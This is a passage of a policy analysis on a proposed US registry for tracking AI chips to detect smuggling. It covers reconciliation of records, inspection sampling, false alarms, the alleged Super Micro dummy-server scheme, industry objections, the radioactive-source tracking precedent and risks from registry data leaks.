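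The capacity sold to each customer is probably the most commercially sensitive field, because it shows who the customers are and how much each one buys. Supporting invoices would add the prices. The sensitivity also depends on who receives the data. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so a cloud company that installs Fleet Intelligence shows its utilisation to a supplier that may also be a competitor.

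### When operators would send the data

Continuous reporting is the quickest way to notice that a chip has disappeared, but if it includes power or utilisation data, it exposes the daily pattern of a company's work. A registry could instead receive only a daily signal that each chip is still active, which would reveal little about the customer and still alert BIS to a missing server within a day or so.

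Periodic summaries don't show daily use. From a twice-yearly report, BIS could learn the largest number of chips Brightriver had rented at once, but not when it started a particular training run. The delay also makes summaries a poor way to catch smuggling while it is happening. The chips in the Malaysian order stayed in the rented data centre for only weeks, so they could have arrived and left between two reports.

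Under a third arrangement, operators would keep detailed records and release them only after an alert, such as a failed location check. BIS would then request the records for particular chips and dates. Because a smuggler might rewrite the records before releasing them, operators could send BIS a hash of each day's log in advance. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this idea to network traffic. A device on the data centre's outside connection would hash and timestamp everything that passed through it, and the operator could later be required to show that its declared work matched the traffic. The device is still a schematic design.

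A hash can prove that a log has not changed since the operator submitted it, but not that the log was true. BIS would also need other evidence to trigger a request for the logs. If Kenari kept its chips at their registered address and secretly rented them to Brightriver, every location check would succeed and nobody would ask for the logs. BIS could make such secret rentals riskier by requesting logs from a few operators at random.

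## How would investigators use the records to find smuggled chips?

BIS would use a registry mainly to look for contradictions, such as a server that its maker reports selling but no buyer reports owning. It would compare companies' records, ask the owner to explain any mismatch, and inspect the site if the explanation was poor. If the chips were gone, it could impose a penalty or pass the case to prosecutors. Most mismatches would probably be innocent, so much of the work would be deciding which ones to pursue.

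### Matching sales with holdings

The basic method is ordinary stock accounting. For each company, BIS would calculate:

expected holdings = opening stock + chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed

Kenari Compute, the invented Malaysian company, bought 100 eight-chip servers. Suppose it later reports selling 20 of them to a dealer in Thailand and scrapping one, which should leave 79. BIS can check the purchase against the server maker's report, the sale against the Thai dealer's, and the scrapping against the recycler's. If the dealer doesn't report buying the 20 servers, their 160 chips are unaccounted for, and either Kenari or the dealer has made a mistake or lied.

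BIS would have to match serial numbers as well as totals, because Kenari could swap ten of its H100 servers for ten older ones and still have 79 servers. Totals can also differ when no chips are missing, for instance when one company counts servers and another counts chips, or when a shipment is in transit on the day both companies file.

IAPS proposes that BIS extend the comparison to export paperwork by checking that the licence, purchase order and end-use statement list the same parties, quantities and destinations. BIS already has the authority to do this, but IAPS found it unclear how systematically BIS does so. IAPS suggests that language models could do much of the reading.

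Matching records works when the companies have no reason to tell the same lie. If Kenari secretly owned the Thai dealer, the dealer would confirm the purchase and the accounts would balance, even if the servers were in Shenzhen. Someone therefore has to check eventually that the chips are where the companies claim they are.

### How many chips to check

An inspector can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose a share f of the chips at a site is missing, and the inspector picks n serial numbers at random from the registry and looks for those chips. Each chip has a probability of 1 − f of being there, so the probability that all n are there is (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore:

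P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, investigators who check 59 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding that at least one is gone. If a smaller share is missing, they need many more checks to have the same chance.

| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

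The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, unless the site is small. 59 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. At a site with 100 servers, with five missing, 45 checks would be enough, because the inspector never picks the same server twice.

The formula assumes that each check is independent, which would be wrong if an inspector sampled chips from the same servers, because smugglers usually take the whole server. An inspector who checked 59 chips by opening eight servers would in effect have made only eight checks, with about a 34 percent chance of finding any chips missing. The inspector should therefore sample servers instead of chips, and should choose which ones to check, because an owner given the choice would show the ones that were still there.

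A clean sample doesn't prove that nothing is missing. If a smuggler had taken only 1 percent of the servers, 59 checks would miss the theft more often than not. The formula also assumes that the inspector can spot a fake left in place of a missing server. If each fake had a 50 percent chance of passing inspection, the 59 checks would detect the theft about 78 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, and if the fakes always passed, no number of checks would detect it.

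### The false-alarm problem

BIS would also run automatic tests across the whole registry, such as flagging every chip that had not replied to a ping for a month. Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms, because most chips are where they should be.

Suppose the registry lists 1,000,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them. Suppose also that a test catches 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

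- True alerts: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- False alerts: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

BIS would have 28,800 alerts, more than two-thirds of them false. If smugglers had diverted only 1,000 chips, the same test would give 900 true alerts and 19,980 false ones, so fewer than one in 20 would be true.

A second test helps a lot if it fails for different reasons from the first. If BIS applied another test with the same error rates to the 28,800 flagged chips, it would be left with 8,100 true alerts and 396 false ones. But the two tests together would miss 1,900 diverted chips instead of 1,000. The improvement would be much smaller if the tests had a common weakness. For example, a server that is switched off will fail a ping and show no power use, so the second result adds little to the first.

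BIS could also check whether alerts cluster at particular sites, because smugglers move whole orders while breakdowns tend to be scattered. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, a site with 800 chips would produce about 16 false alerts, so 400 alerts there would stand out. The cause might still be a power cut or a network fault, which BIS could check by phoning the site.

### Asking for an explanation, then inspecting

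The easiest next step is to ask the owner for an explanation. A good explanation would include something that another company can confirm, such as the manufacturer's record of a returned chip or the buyer's report of a resale. BIS should set a short deadline, because an owner with several months could forge paperwork or buy replacement servers.

Asking about missing chips can warn a smuggler. That risk is small when a large cloud company is missing a few chips, so a letter is enough. When a new company can't account for hundreds of servers, BIS would do better to inspect first and ask questions on site.

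IAPS sets out how an inspection could work. The company being inspected sends BIS or an accredited auditor its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the staff's credentials, look for a random sample of the serial numbers, test that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. They take time-stamped photographs and write a report that BIS can use when the company next applies for a licence.

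If BIS asks for all this beforehand, the company also learns that inspectors are coming. IAPS allows for unannounced visits, and a registry would make them easier because BIS would already have the serial numbers and the declared address. Inspectors could ask for the rack map when they arrive.

Inspections can be useful even when the records are poor. IAPS notes that an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips a company bought could still discover that its building is too small to hold them. But inspectors usually visit the places that companies have declared. IAPS points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A registry inspection in Johor can show that servers are missing, but investigators will need other information to learn where they went.

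### The Super Micro case

The largest chip-smuggling prosecution so far offers a hard test for a registry, because the defendants allegedly deceived people who were already checking. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route:

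1. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers. Prosecutors call it Company-1.
2. Super Micro, often after assembling the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to China without a licence.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this as the value of the smuggled goods, but the department claims more specifically that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

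Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

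The defendants and their associates allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, for inspection. Some were in a rented warehouse when Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and labels, which they put on the dummies and their boxes. IAPS, citing the indictment, reports that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

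Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

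On 8 December, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

### Which records would have exposed the scheme

If the allegations are true, a registry built only on company reports would have missed the smuggling. Insiders at the seller and executives at the buyer were cooperating, so both companies would have reported the same sales and end user. The serial numbers in the warehouse would also have matched the records.

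| Record or check | Likely result in the alleged scheme |
|---|---|
| Seller's and buyer's reports | Fooled, because both sides would have given the same false end user |
| Serial numbers on labels | Fooled by the moved stickers |
| Data-centre lease | Fooled if BIS accepted Company-1's copy; useful if BIS asked the landlord |
| Shipping records | Useful if BIS obtained the logistics company's own files and they were accurate |
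| Deadline for each chip's first ping | Would have flagged the servers, since the dummies could not reply |
| Switching on a server and checking its key | Would have exposed a dummy at once |

The last check would have been the most decisive. If all the real servers were gone, testing one machine would have been enough to show it, but reading 59 stickers, or even 5,900, would have found nothing wrong. A warehouse may not have the power and cooling to run a server normally, but an inspector could test a few elsewhere or open them to look for working chips.

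The ping deadline would have worked earlier and without a visit. Company-1 could have replied that its data centre was not ready, a common and often true excuse, but this would have become less believable as the orders grew. At roughly $400,000 a server, the price in the $120 million Malaysian order, $2.5 billion would buy about 6,000 servers. They would need about 60 megawatts at full load, and few companies would leave that much expensive equipment in boxes for long.

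Even a 90-day deadline would have been too slow to stop the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China within weeks. But Company-1 was buying for about two years, so if BIS had noticed in 2024 that the first batches never came online, it could have stopped most of the later sales.

BIS would also have seen the evidence without depending on Super Micro's managers. The company's compliance team had noticed the unusual orders, but one of the alleged conspirators sat on the company's board. Liaw or Chang would have found it much harder to suppress automatic alerts to BIS.

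Ownership records would have been less useful for detecting the later alleged sales to Megaspeed. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw allegedly told Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. A registry would have listed the Japanese company. If it had also recorded sellers' compliance holds and the broker for each order, BIS could have searched for large orders that the same broker placed for new customers soon after a hold, and might have noticed the connection.

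Much of the published evidence consists of text messages and camera footage, which prosecutors can use to show what the defendants knew. A registry could have led prosecutors to the case sooner, but they would still have needed that kind of evidence to prove intent.

### What a recovered serial number proves

An investigation can also start with a chip that has turned up in China. BIS can do little investigating there, so it would mostly depend on serial numbers that appear in photographs or documents, such as the Shanghai loan filings in which Bloomberg found a Blackwell rack. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces in a search that was far from complete. Many of the listings included photographs, and any legible serial number would be a lead.

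Investigators have traced smuggled chips in this way before. Grunewald and Fist note that researchers uncovered large-scale smuggling to Russia with the help of Ukrainian soldiers, who collected Russian military hardware. Nobody collects chips from Chinese data centres, so BIS would have far fewer serial numbers to trace.

Suppose a photograph from Shenzhen shows the number of a server that Kenari bought. In the registry, BIS finds that an inspector saw the server working in Johor on 3 March and that nobody has reported a sale since. The server therefore probably left Johor after that date, and BIS can question Kenari without tracing each earlier sale.

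The number does not prove that Kenari smuggled the server. A thief may have taken it, or Kenari may have sold it to a dealer who promised to file the report and didn't. The photograph might also be misleading, since a seller could copy a number from another machine. If the chip itself were available, a reply signed with its secret key would be much better evidence of its identity. BIS would also have to check that no licence covered the shipment.

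Kenari's later reports could matter more than the number. If Kenari declared in June that the server was still in Johor, but the photograph dates from April, it has either made a serious mistake or filed a false report. Two machines with the same number would also be strong evidence that someone had moved or copied a label.

Given the alleged sticker-swapping, a genuine server in China may no longer have its original label. The registry should therefore include the numbers stored electronically in the chips as well as the number printed on the server.

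### Who is liable after a resale

A foreign dealer who sends a controlled server to China without a licence is liable under US law, wherever the dealer bought it. IAPS explains that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own, but the Justice Department must bring any criminal charges and usually has to extradite the defendant.

Companies further up the chain, such as Nvidia and the server makers, are generally not responsible for a reseller's later sales unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, though ignoring warning signs is no defence. According to Grunewald and Fist, a US Senate subcommittee's majority staff recommended in December 2024 that BIS charge companies with knowing violations when they fail to investigate serious warning signs.

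A registry could make knowledge easier to prove. Suppose BIS told a server maker that 200 of the servers it had sold to Kenari were missing, and the maker sold Kenari 200 more the next month without asking why. The maker could hardly claim that it had seen no warning signs. But the notice would have to be specific. If BIS sent sellers thousands of alerts that were mostly false, a company could reasonably argue that it had little reason to take another one seriously.

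The registry would also help investigators tell innocent sellers from guilty ones in a long chain of sales. If Kenari sold its servers to the Thai dealer, who confirmed receipt and then sent them to Shenzhen, Kenari's report would be good evidence in its defence. Honest resellers would therefore have a reason to file promptly.

Penalties can be hard to enforce. The main charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison, but two of the four defendants are fugitives, and Inquisitr reports that Shao is believed to be in China. A shell company can also close before BIS fines it. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that Congress is considering larger fines, but these would mostly deter companies with assets or business in the United States. For other companies, BIS's most useful response may be to add them to the Entity List and stop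 their suppliers from selling to them.

### Whether BIS could handle the work

BIS would struggle to use a registry well with the staff it had in mid-2025. At that time, it had a total budget of $191 million and six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. In May 2024, it reportedly employed only two Mandarin speakers.

IAPS estimates that every million chips would require about 70 inspection visits a month, or 840 a year. If those six officers did them all, each would make 140 visits a year, or nearly three a week, in addition to checking every other kind of controlled product. False alarms would also take up staff time. If an analyst spent two hours on each alert, the 28,800 alerts in the earlier example would keep about 30 people busy for a year.

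The Trump administration asked Congress to raise BIS's budget to $313 million in fiscal year 2026 and $450 million in 2027. IAPS thinks even the 2027 request, which is more than twice the 2025 budget, would not fully close the gap. IAPS also describes the agency's technology as outdated. Matching millions of serial numbers requires software, so BIS would need a working database before extra inspectors could make full use of the records.

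The workload is also growing. The November 2026 rule will bring in licence applications from five more countries, and BIS will have to read them whether or not it builds a registry. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that Commerce has been engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. That could create more work than it saves, because companies that don't understand a new form will fill it in wrongly and produce more mismatches for BIS to investigate.

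IAPS proposes letting private auditors do much of the checking, with BIS accrediting them and reviewing the difficult cases. No accreditation system for this exists yet. Using private auditors would provide more inspectors than BIS could hire quickly, but the company under inspection should not choose its own auditor, as the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro allegations shows.

More staff would not help if senior officials ignored what the staff found. Some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). If they are right, BIS already had leads it wasn't using, and a registry would have added more unused leads.

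Tips from insiders might be a cheaper source of good leads than automatic alerts. Grunewald and Fist propose rewards for people who report export violations, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards would be especially useful when the seller and buyer are both lying, because warehouse workers and drivers may still know the truth. If a worker reported a warehouse full of dummy servers, BIS could quickly check whether the report fitted the registry's records, then send someone to test a server by switching it on.

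## Would companies and foreign governments supply accurate records?

The companies with the best records are generally the least likely to smuggle chips. A large cloud company already must know where its servers are, so it could copy much of what a registry needs from its own inventory. A small reseller may keep poor records, and a dishonest one profits by falsifying them. Many resellers are also outside the United States, where BIS has less power to make them answer and local law may prohibit them from answering.

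### Large cloud companies and small resellers

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its in-house AI chips across all its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Such a company also has a lot to lose from a false report. If BIS cut off its supply of Nvidia chips, the company would lose far more than it could earn by selling a few servers to China.

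A reseller that plans to close after one large order does not need to worry about losing future supply. According to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, smugglers can set up a shell company online within days for as little as a few thousand dollars. If a $400,000 server sold in China for 10 percent more, the profit on that one machine would pay for several shell companies.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking would burden responsible American companies and do little to stop smugglers, who hide behind resellers and complicated financing. He is probably right that responsible companies would do most of the paperwork, but their reports can still expose dishonest companies. BIS would learn of a shell company from the server maker that supplied it, even if the shell company filed a false report or none.

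Sellers also have more reason than buyers to report a sale promptly. A seller wants a record that the chips are now someone else's responsibility, while a buyer accepts that responsibility by confirming delivery and may prefer to wait. BIS could treat the seller as the holder until the buyer confirms. Sellers would then press their customers for confirmation and might refuse a second order from anyone who had not confirmed the first.

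### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposes the Chip Security Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips.

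Neuffer objects to technology inside the chip, such as location checks. His objection doesn't apply to a database of sales, because a company can report a serial number and a buyer without changing the chip. He was also writing before the House committee approved its version later that month. That version would accept audits as an alternative.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia privately took a different view. In an interview in MIT Technology Review, he recalled its representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

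Foster's recollection is weak evidence alone, since he wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports it. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia now also requires some foreign cloud companies to install software that estimates where their chips are. A rough location check therefore seems feasible for a chip with an internet connection. Some data centres have no such connection, as CSIS notes, and would need inspections instead.

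These checks have not been tested on a large scale against smugglers. Trade associations want companies to validate the technology at global scale before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since a global test would require global deployment. BIS could avoid the problem by starting with new chips in a few countries and expanding the scheme if it worked.

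Some of the bill's supporters also have a financial interest in it. NBC News reported that six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026, arguing that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive. The companies acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit because they develop tracking technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying NBC's report.

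Chipmakers may also worry about what would come after a registry. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A company willing to file sales reports might still oppose a reporting requirement if it expected licensing to follow.

### Owners outside the United States

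US export law applies to controlled chips abroad, but BIS can't easily make a foreign company file a form. Convergence Analysis suggests that the US could threaten to deny non-reporting companies access to American supply chains, including future AI chips. This would probably work on a Malaysian cloud company that wanted Nvidia's next generation, but not on a shell company created for one order.

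BIS would also need foreign governments' help. It has no power to inspect a data centre in Johor without the owner's consent or help from the Malaysian authorities. Malaysia has some reason to cooperate, because its data-centre industry relies on American chips. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or tranship them. BIS could compare those permits with the registry if Malaysia agreed to share them, but a smuggler who ignored the American rules might ignore the Malaysian permit requirement too.

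Privacy law would mainly affect the ownership records, because a beneficial owner's date of birth and passport number are personal data, while a chip's serial number and a company's address usually aren't. Under the European Union's data-protection law, a German company would need a legal basis to send those personal details to a US agency, and a demand from BIS would not normally be enough by itself. BIS could ask for the names of parent companies in routine reports and seek personal details through the German authorities when it had a specific suspicion. This would be slower but would keep most of the passport numbers out of the database.

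Data-localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside a country, vary more. They often cover government, financial or health records, so a list of servers would usually be easier to send abroad than detailed logs of what a government's servers were doing.

Chinese law is a more serious obstacle, because the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without the government's approval. A Chinese company that lawfully bought H200s might therefore be unable to tell BIS when it moved or resold them. Nvidia could report the original sale, and BIS could make later reports a condition of the licence, but China could still block those later reports. BIS would then have to choose between refusing the sale and accepting a record that ended at delivery.

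### China's response

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, as CSIS describes. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or allow someone to disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. The summons came weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, so public discussion of tracking may have been enough to cause trouble for Nvidia in China.

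CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach and as a reason to buy Chinese chips. But China was already using the earlier export controls to justify investment in domestic chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. That makes it hard to know how many sales American companies would lose because of tracking, since China might have bought fewer American chips anyway.

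A registry that relied only on sales reports would be harder to attack on these grounds, because it would put nothing inside the chip. China could still truthfully tell other countries that Washington was keeping a list of their data centres.

### Lost sales or easier exports

Some critics think tracking would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that tracking would raise doubts about the reliability of American AI technology, and that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet partly over worries about US control of its software. It also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given the US government access to the encryption keys in people's devices. Foreign companies responded by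 marketing alternatives as more private.

Both examples show that buyers care about foreign control, but they involve much more of it than a registry would. A registry would tell a government who owned a server, not let it read private messages as the keys to a Clipper chip would. AI chip buyers also have fewer alternatives than buyers of fighter jets or encryption, since Nvidia and AMD dominate the market. CSIS suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from distrust of American chips, but they would first need chips that could compete with Nvidia's. Chinese suppliers may be a more immediate threat in countries that don't mind depending on China.

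Burga makes the opposite case, that verifiable chips could be made easier to export. In 2025, companies in many countries could each import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. He proposed cutting this limit to 200 for companies in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keeping the higher limit for chips with approved security features, such as location checks. BIS has since withdrawn the rules he wanted to amend, but it could apply the same principle to licences.

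His precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer and advertise services that meet that standard. The comparison is imperfect because encryption protects data wherever it goes, while a registry entry doesn't stop anyone from shipping a server to Shenzhen. BIS would therefore have less reason to relax its rules for registration alone.

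A registry would probably attract buyers in some countries and repel them in others. Since November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia have needed a licence for new AI chips, so many would register if it made approval faster. BIS already offers data centres a similar bargain in its validated end-user scheme. But a German company that usually needs no licence would get only extra paperwork.

Faster approval should require passing checks as well as submitting registration forms. If registering were enough, smugglers would use shell companies to qualify.

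### The registry for radioactive sources

The US government runs a registry with stricter reporting rules than most proposed chip registries. The National Source Tracking System covers the more dangerous radioactive sources, sealed capsules that hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to find flaws in welds. Most are no larger than a fingernail. A terrorist could use a stolen one in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Congress ordered the system in 2005, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) launched it in December 2008.

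The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires holders to report whenever they make, transfer, receive, dismantle or dispose of a tracked radioactive source. For a transfer, the sender reports the serial number, the recipient's address and licence number, and the expected arrival date. The recipient files a separate report when the source arrives. Both reports are due by the close of the next business day, whereas Grunewald and Fist would give chip owners a month.

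Holders must correct an error within five business days of discovering it. Each January they must also compare the sources they physically have with their entries in the system, file any missing reports and confirm that the entries are correct. The NRC's *NSTS Annual Inventory Reconciliation* explains that a company with online access can confirm its entries by opening its list, pressing a button and entering a name and date. A careless company could do this without checking its physical inventory.

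Canada has a similar registry, and its nuclear regulator sends inspectors to compare the records with the actual stock. The CNSC's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2025* says that companies complied in 66 of 72 inspections. Only two of the six failures involved poor tracking or incomplete records, and the other four concerned reporting periods. Canada also requires companies to report domestic transfers 24 hours in advance and exports seven days in advance. Advance notice would be especially useful for chips, because BIS could stop a suspicious shipment instead of trying to trace it afterwards.

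### What the audits found

The American system's early records had many gaps. In December 2009, 106 of 560 transfers, or 19 percent, had gone at least six months without a receipt, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010). Nobody reported a lost source during the audit. Some reports were stuck in a backlog, and others were duplicates or described shipments that had never happened.

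Much of the trouble came from paperwork. A contractor entered about 70 percent of that month's transactions by hand, often from incomplete or illegible faxes. By May 2010 only 41 percent of holders had a user with online access. Getting access required a notarised form and a smart card, and nearly half of those surveyed had waited two to six months for it. These problems have since become less common. The NRC said in 2026 that 73 percent of reports arrive through the online system or as data files, and about 1 percent by fax or post, but it gave no new figure for missing receipts.

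If a chip registry had the same failure rate, BIS would struggle to find the real smuggling among the clerical errors. Suppose companies sold 125,000 eight-chip servers in a year, and 19 percent of the sales still had no receipt after six months. Nearly 24,000 servers, containing 190,000 chips, would appear to be missing. That is more than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024.

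A second weakness is that the system tracks only the two most dangerous of five categories of source. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used shell companies and forged licences to buy category 3 sources from two vendors, then refused the deliveries on arrival (*Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, 2022). GAO warned that a buyer could combine several such purchases into a category 2 quantity.

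The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* confirms that the tracking system would not have detected the purchases because the sources were below its threshold. However, a third vendor spotted a forged licence. In 2016, GAO had recommended adding category 3 sources to the system, but the NRC's commissioners decided against it, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability*. As a result, the agency can't easily tell how many of these sources exist or where they are, according to GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023).

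The 100-item threshold in Grunewald and Fist's proposal for chips has the same weakness. A smuggler could place several orders of 99 servers each through different shell companies. BIS could make this harder by adding up each owner's purchases over a year, but it would first have to discover that the companies had the same owner.

### What reporting would cost

Judging by the NRC's figures, filling in the forms would probably be cheap. The agency estimates that holders of radioactive sources spend 2,181 hours a year on reports, at a cost of about $690,000, and that running the system costs the agency $3.4 million. An online submission takes about five minutes and covers three transactions on average.

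If each of the 125,000 servers needed three reports in its first year, companies would spend about 10,000 hours on the reports at the same rate. This would cost $3.2 million at the NRC's figure of $317 an hour, and the servers would be worth roughly $50 billion. The estimate leaves out stocktaking, staff training and time spent answering BIS's questions, which would probably cost more than the reports. CSIS expects location checks to bring similar ongoing costs for audits and for coordination between legal, engineering and sales staff.

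Small companies would feel these costs most. About 48 percent of the companies reporting to the NRC are small businesses, and the agency does not let them report less often, because their radioactive sources are just as dangerous. The case against exempting small companies is at least as strong for chips, since an exemption for small resellers would cover many of the companies most likely to divert them.

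BIS could keep costs down by asking for less information. The NRC added 97 optional fields to its system for companies' convenience, and no company has ever used them.

### How well the comparison fits

The source registry is much smaller than a chip registry would be. It tracked more than 77,000 sources in 2020, according to the NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit*.

| | Tracked radioactive sources in the US | AI chips |
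|---|---|---|
| Number | More than 77,000 in 2020 | Millions |
| Who reports | About 977 licence holders | Chipmakers, server makers, resellers and owners in many countries |
| Movement | Tracking ends when a source is exported | Diversion usually happens after export |
| Resale | Only to another licence holder | Often through several dealers, with no licence needed in many countries |
| Reason to hide a transfer | Usually none | Profit from selling to China |

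The difference in size is probably the easiest to deal with, because software can process millions of reports if companies send them in a standard format. Licensing is a more important difference, because the NRC and state regulators know who may hold a dangerous source before anyone sells one. For the two tracked categories, the sender must also check with the regulator or an online system that the buyer's licence is valid. Senders make about 11,000 of these checks a year.

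Sellers could be required to look up each buyer in the chip registry before shipping. A shell company could still register under a false owner, but it would have to do so before receiving any chips, so BIS would have a chance to investigate.

The source registry also relies mostly on reports from people who have little reason to lie. A hospital that forgets to confirm a delivery usually gains nothing, so a reminder may be enough. A chip reseller that doesn't confirm one might be using the delay to move the servers to China, so BIS would need a stronger response, such as barring further sales to that buyer until an inspector had seen the last delivery.

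## What could an attacker do with the registry's data?

The more fully companies complied with a registry, the more useful it would be to anyone who broke into it. For example, a thief could locate servers in Johor using the same up-to-date list that BIS would use to notice that one had gone missing. Sastry and colleagues include leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through its chips. The harm from a leak would depend on which fields the registry held, who obtained them and what that person could already learn elsewhere.

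### Why combined records reveal more

An attacker could learn more by combining a registry's entries, most of which would reveal fairly little on their own. Kenari Compute, the invented Malaysian company, keeps 100 servers in Tebrau Data's building. The server maker's invoice records the sale, Tebrau's meter shows that a tenant uses about a megawatt, and Kenari's bills show that Brightriver, an AI developer in Hangzhou, rents all 800 chips. Someone with all three records would know that Brightriver's work depends on one room in Malaysia, and would know which two companies to hack, bribe or pressure to interrupt it.

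A collection of data can be sensitive even when no single item in it is, which security specialists call the aggregation problem. A registry would make the problem worse because it would hold the same fields for every company in a searchable form. Reporters had to visit addresses in two countries to learn where one company, Megaspeed, really operated. A spy with a stolen copy of the registry could take a few seconds to rank every building in Malaysia by its number of AI chips, or to list every site a particular developer uses.

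Combined records also expose people who never filed anything. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the US government, disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had not applied for a check, according to an OPM statement quoted by the Homeland Security Digital Library. Most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. A breach of a chip registry could similarly expose landlords, shareholders and remote customers. Brightriver might never deal with BIS, but its business with Kenari would be in the database.

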